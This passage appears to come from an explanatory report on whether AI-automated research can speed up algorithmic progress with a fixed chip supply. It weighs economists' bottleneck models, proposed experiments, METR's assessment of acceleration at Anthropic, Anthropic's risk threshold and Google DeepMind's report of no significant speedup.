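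The most pessimistic case for a developer with fixed chips is the economists' extreme formula in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. Millions of AI researchers could then greatly improve algorithms without any benefit to the developer.

The paper also gives a reason to doubt that history supports this formula. Researchers may have found so many methods that favour large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods that make the best use of a fixed amount of compute. Academic laboratories have always needed such methods, but they have far fewer resources. If everyone faced a long chip shortage, more researchers might look for these methods, but nobody knows how many remain to be found.

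Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, write in a note for METR (2026) that none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Dividing research among many AI researchers

Most of these models assume that more researchers always bring more progress, if only a little. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that there is a limit to how much progress more researchers can bring at any given time. A second team that discovers the same algorithm as the first adds nothing, whereas a second factory that does the same work as the first doubles the output of goods. Extra researchers help only if someone can split the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

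Some research steps also have to wait for others. If each experiment takes a week and its design depends on the result of the last one, a laboratory can complete 52 in a year, no matter how many researchers it has. More chips would let it run more series in parallel, but only faster chips or better software would shorten each series. A fixed stock of chips rules out faster chips, so this limit should matter more in a shortage.

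Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, adds to the standard model the ability to divide, coordinate and recombine research, which includes tools that let teams of AI agents work together. Research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the ability to use them. If that ability grows as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual predictions hold. If it grows more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than efficiency, progress still explodes, but later. If it grows even more slowly, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

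AI researchers have some advantages over people here, since they can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects a large increase in how many can work together, though there may still be a limit. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a smaller, more varied group of people. The results of METR's agents in the NanoGPT speedrun are consistent with this, since they levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, but the agents could equally have run out of easy ideas.

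His argument can only weaken the case for an explosion. If r is below 1, progress on fixed chips still fades in his model. He thinks an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict what happens.

### Experiments that could settle the argument

Ho and Whitfill think economists have learned most of what they can from existing data, and that experiments are the best way to find out more. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how many improvements each group finds. Other experiments would measure how much progress comes from better data, and how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

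*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes varying labour as well. A company could give similar teams the same problem, such as reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of error, and randomly assign each team an ordinary budget, extra labour, extra compute or both. With equal weights on the two inputs, quadrupling only the labour should produce 1.6 times as much progress if σ is 0.5 and twice as much if σ is 1. Differences between teams could easily hide a gap that small.

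AI agents would make the test cheaper and more informative. A company can give a team 100 times as many agents, which it can't easily do with people. The predicted gain is then 2× if σ is 0.5 and 10× if σ is 1, and these results would be easy to tell apart.

Trammell suggests a similar test of his own limit, in which larger and larger groups of agents work on NanoGPT for the same length of time. If progress levelled off as the groups grew, the cause could be a lack of compute or too much duplicated work. Also varying the compute budget would help distinguish these causes. If more compute restarted progress, experiments were the bottleneck. Otherwise, poor coordination or a shortage of ideas would be more likely.

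The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be opinions, but these managers divide real budgets between researchers and compute.

None of the small experiments can test whether research needs experiments near the size of the largest models, which is the central disagreement. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that checking the results at the frontier would take as much compute as a frontier training run, which only a few companies have.

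## Assessments from inside AI companies

The few companies that could run such experiments already have records of how fast their own methods have improved, and some of this information became public in late 2026. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, while Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own research. Both companies were adding chips throughout, so neither result directly measures progress with a fixed supply of chips.

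### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on work done from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, METR also saw historical data on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms in pre-training and reinforcement learning, and on improvements in its use of data and chips. This data might show how much of each year's gain depended on larger training runs.

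Outsiders can't check METR's work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had submitted a report of around 100 pages. Under their agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on the removed material, but not what the material was. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would have helped other companies go faster. He also said that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis.

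Full publication might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team disagreed about the conclusions.

### A doubling on a benchmark index

Anthropic measures its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

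The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give figures from 1.1× to 2.9×, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The figure also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7× with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of these newer models finished training between July and October 2026.

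The newest models also make a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a single jump, though both may have happened. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The trend after the jump was 1.63 times as steep as before. If the steeper trend began ten weeks later, to allow time for the new model to help with research, it was 1.69 times as steep. A jump adds to the first year's gain but not to the gains in later years. For example, a jump of 4 points and a new rate of 25 points a year would also give 29 points in the first year, but only 25 in the second.

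| Estimate for Anthropic | Speedup | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR, main analysis of the index | 1.9× | 1.5× to 2.8× (95%) |
| METR, other assumptions about task difficulty | None given | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| METR, judgment from all its evidence | About 2× | 1.3× to 3× |
| Anthropic, with Haiku 5.5 | 1.7× | None given |
| dprkay, with a jump | 1.6× to 1.7× | None given |

METR lists reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. But the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical effects.

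### A late start with reasoning models?

Across all developers, the main acceleration came earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its public index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared.

The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this was mostly an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024. Their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, much as OpenAI's had at least a year earlier. If the frontier had sped up twice, progress should now be four times as fast as at first, but each company has sped up only once. Perhaps Anthropic just benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, and AI assistance contributed little to the speedup.

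This could explain why the acceleration began, and METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. But Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the delay would have to come from the scale of its reinforcement learning, not from discovering the method late. METR thinks the causes changed over time, and by October 2026 it credited AI with roughly 80% of the speedup. That figure is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and another preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

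If nostalgebraist is right, the outlook on fixed chips is worse, because a developer can't repeat the rapid early growth of reinforcement learning.

### Training compute kept growing at its old rate

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute could still have kept growing several-fold a year, as long as that growth didn't speed up, so METR's conclusion doesn't show that Anthropic improved without more chips.

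An example with the cautious figures of 4× a year for training compute and 3× for algorithms shows the difference. Effective compute then grows 12× a year. Suppose the index rises by a fixed amount for each doubling of effective compute. For the index to rise twice as fast, effective compute has to grow 12² or 144× a year, and if training compute still grows 4×, the algorithms have to supply the rest:

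144 / 4 = 36× a year

That is 3.3 times the old rate of algorithmic progress, counted in doublings. If algorithms had been improving 10× a year, the new rate would have to be 2.6 times the old one. Cotra (2026) gives a similar range of 2.5 to 3 times in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Taken at face value, this means that the effective compute of a developer that can't enlarge its training runs would still grow 36× a year, three times the growth factor that chips and algorithms together used to provide. But the developer would need to keep finding new methods at the same pace, and Anthropic found its methods while its supply of chips for experiments was growing.

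METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Even if METR is right, its finding applies to a company that expects more chips, so it provides little evidence about progress without them.

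### The contribution of research compute

Tadepalli objects that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in research compute. He starts from a formula in which research labour has an exponent of 0.55 and research compute an exponent of 0.45. If AI makes researchers m times as productive and the company multiplies its research compute by k, then

change in pace = m^0.55 × k^0.45

A company that wants to make the most of its money keeps adding compute until one more chip costs as much as the extra progress is worth. When researchers test more ideas, each chip becomes more valuable, so the company buys more of them. If chips always cost the same and progress keeps its value, the best choice in this formula is k = m. The pace then rises by a factor of m, and labour accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies these shares to the 80% that METR credits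 to AI:

AI: 0.80 × 0.55 = 44%

Research compute: 0.80 × 0.45 = 36%

The remaining 20% is the part that METR already attributed to other causes.

Some of what Anthropic's researchers told METR supports this view. One said people can now try ten ideas and see which work. Another said they were now short only of ideas and compute, not code.

The weakest assumption is that chips always cost the same. In a shortage, a company has to pay more for each additional chip or take it from training runs and paying customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) reports Tadepalli's answer that the cost would have to rise very steeply for METR's figure to hold. For labour to account for 80% of the joint effect of labour and compute, the cost of an additional chip would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of research compute. In the formula, this means k = m^0.3, so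 a fourfold rise in productivity would lead the company to increase its research compute by only about half. Hopper rentals have been renewed at up to twice the original price, which suggests that costs have risen a lot but doesn't show how they vary with the amount one company buys.

Tadepalli inferred the amount of research compute Anthropic added by estimating how much would have been profitable, not by observing it. The company's stock-market filing provides a partial check. The R&D share of its compute spending rose from about 52% to 66%, which by itself gave research and training 1.27 times as much compute as a constant share would have. Total spending was also growing quickly, but without knowing whether it grew faster than before, one can't tell if the full adjustment took place.

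His exponents probably overstate AI's contribution. If compute accounted for two-thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill guess, the same method would attribute only 27% of the acceleration to AI.

METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% may both be right, because they can measure different things. If Anthropic added research compute because AI had made it more useful, then without AI it would have bought less, and it is fair to credit AI with the gains from that compute as well as its direct effect. A developer that can't get more chips needs to know what AI would have achieved without the added compute. In Tadepalli's model, 44% of a doubling makes progress about 1.4 times as fast as before. Even that assumes research compute keeps growing at its earlier rate, so progress on a fixed stock would be slower still.

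AI agents that do research also need chips to run. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic had more than 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by usage each used at least $7,500 worth of tokens a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier, according to dprkay's reading of a company chart. If those tokens cost OpenAI a tenth of the list price, as dprkay supposes, each of these researchers used at least $750 of compute a day, enough to rent about 16 H100s around the clock at $2 an hour each. A company with a fixed stock of chips could double this usage only a few more times before agents took a large share of the chips from experiments.

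### Staff estimates of their own productivity

Anthropic employees estimated in informal Slack polls in October 2026 that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Staff voted with emoji reactions and probably gave their answers little thought. It is hard to imagine how long a month's work would have taken without AI, especially for people who now do different work because AI has made it easy. And a researcher who writes experiments 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for the results. With an exponent of 0.55 on labour and no added compute, a true 12-fold gain would speed up algorithmic progress by

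12^0.55 ≈ 3.9×

Cotra nevertheless finds the 12× plausible. She estimates that algorithms are improving 2 to 3 times as fast as before. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and compute hasn't grown any faster, labour must be 4 to 9 times as productive, the square of that speedup. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises the productivity estimate to about 10 times.

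Her estimate depends on the assumption that Tadepalli disputes. If Anthropic increased its research compute in proportion to its researchers' productivity, a gain of 2 to 3 times would be enough, and the staff's estimate would be about four to six times too high. The agreement between her calculation and the polls therefore only weakly supports either.

There are other reasons to be careful with such surveys. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

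Controlled trials avoid this problem, but they haven't kept up with the models. In METR's trial with software developers in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. In a February update, METR (2026) thought AI was probably helping developers more by then, but its newer trial gave only very weak evidence of how much. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

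Records of output are less subjective but also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies each researcher's total output more than doubled. He assumed that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. In September, Anthropic said that its AI model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development and collaborated on about 90%. A company could have the same shares whether AI had sped up its work a lot or a little.

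### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's description of the July 2026 version, the threshold requires that the company observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that AI, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, be a plausible cause.

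Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had made its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also said that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

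Anthropic then told investors in a filing for its stock offering that it might soon meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, and that it based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and adds little to METR's evidence about how fast algorithms have already improved. Tadepalli's objection is also relevant to the second condition, because faster growth in research compute is one of the inputs that the policy is meant to separate from AI's contribution.

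### Google DeepMind's report of no significant speedup

In its October 2026 report on the Gemini 4 Argon model, Google DeepMind found no statistically significant acceleration in an internal index built from 92 tests, according to the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). After 1 April 2026, the index rose by 0.118 points a month, 1.3 times the earlier rate of 0.091.

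The two companies' results are closer than they appear. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3× at Anthropic, and about six months of data from a few models can't rule out a larger speedup at Google. But DeepMind's other evidence also suggests a modest effect. The company surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists and concluded that its research as a whole had not sped up significantly. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, but people still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs went wrong.

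The share of code changes that staff handed over to an agent entirely rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. If all changes used to take equal effort, the delegated ones now took none and the rest took as long as before, staff would get through the same work only

1 / (1 − 0.119) ≈ 1.14

times as fast. The real gain in coding is presumably larger, since AI also helps with the other 88%.

Argon scored above the trend. DeepMind attributed this to more investment and computing power, not to AI speeding up the research. A company without access to more chips could not have improved its model in the same way.

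Some Google leaders have sounded more confident than the report about AI's contribution. Around the time it came out, co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. On 29 November, The News International reported that Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu had called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI) a major factor in the lab's recent gains. AI's effect may have grown in the weeks after the report, or Kavukcuoglu may have been counting help that had not yet measurably changed the trend.

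Vihan Jain, who leads DeepMind's work on self-improvement, sees a turning point when a post-training team requests an allowance of Argon's time instead of raw chips. That would suggest the team expects more progress from AI labour than from further experiments. But Argon also runs on chips, so granting the request would still use the same limited supply.
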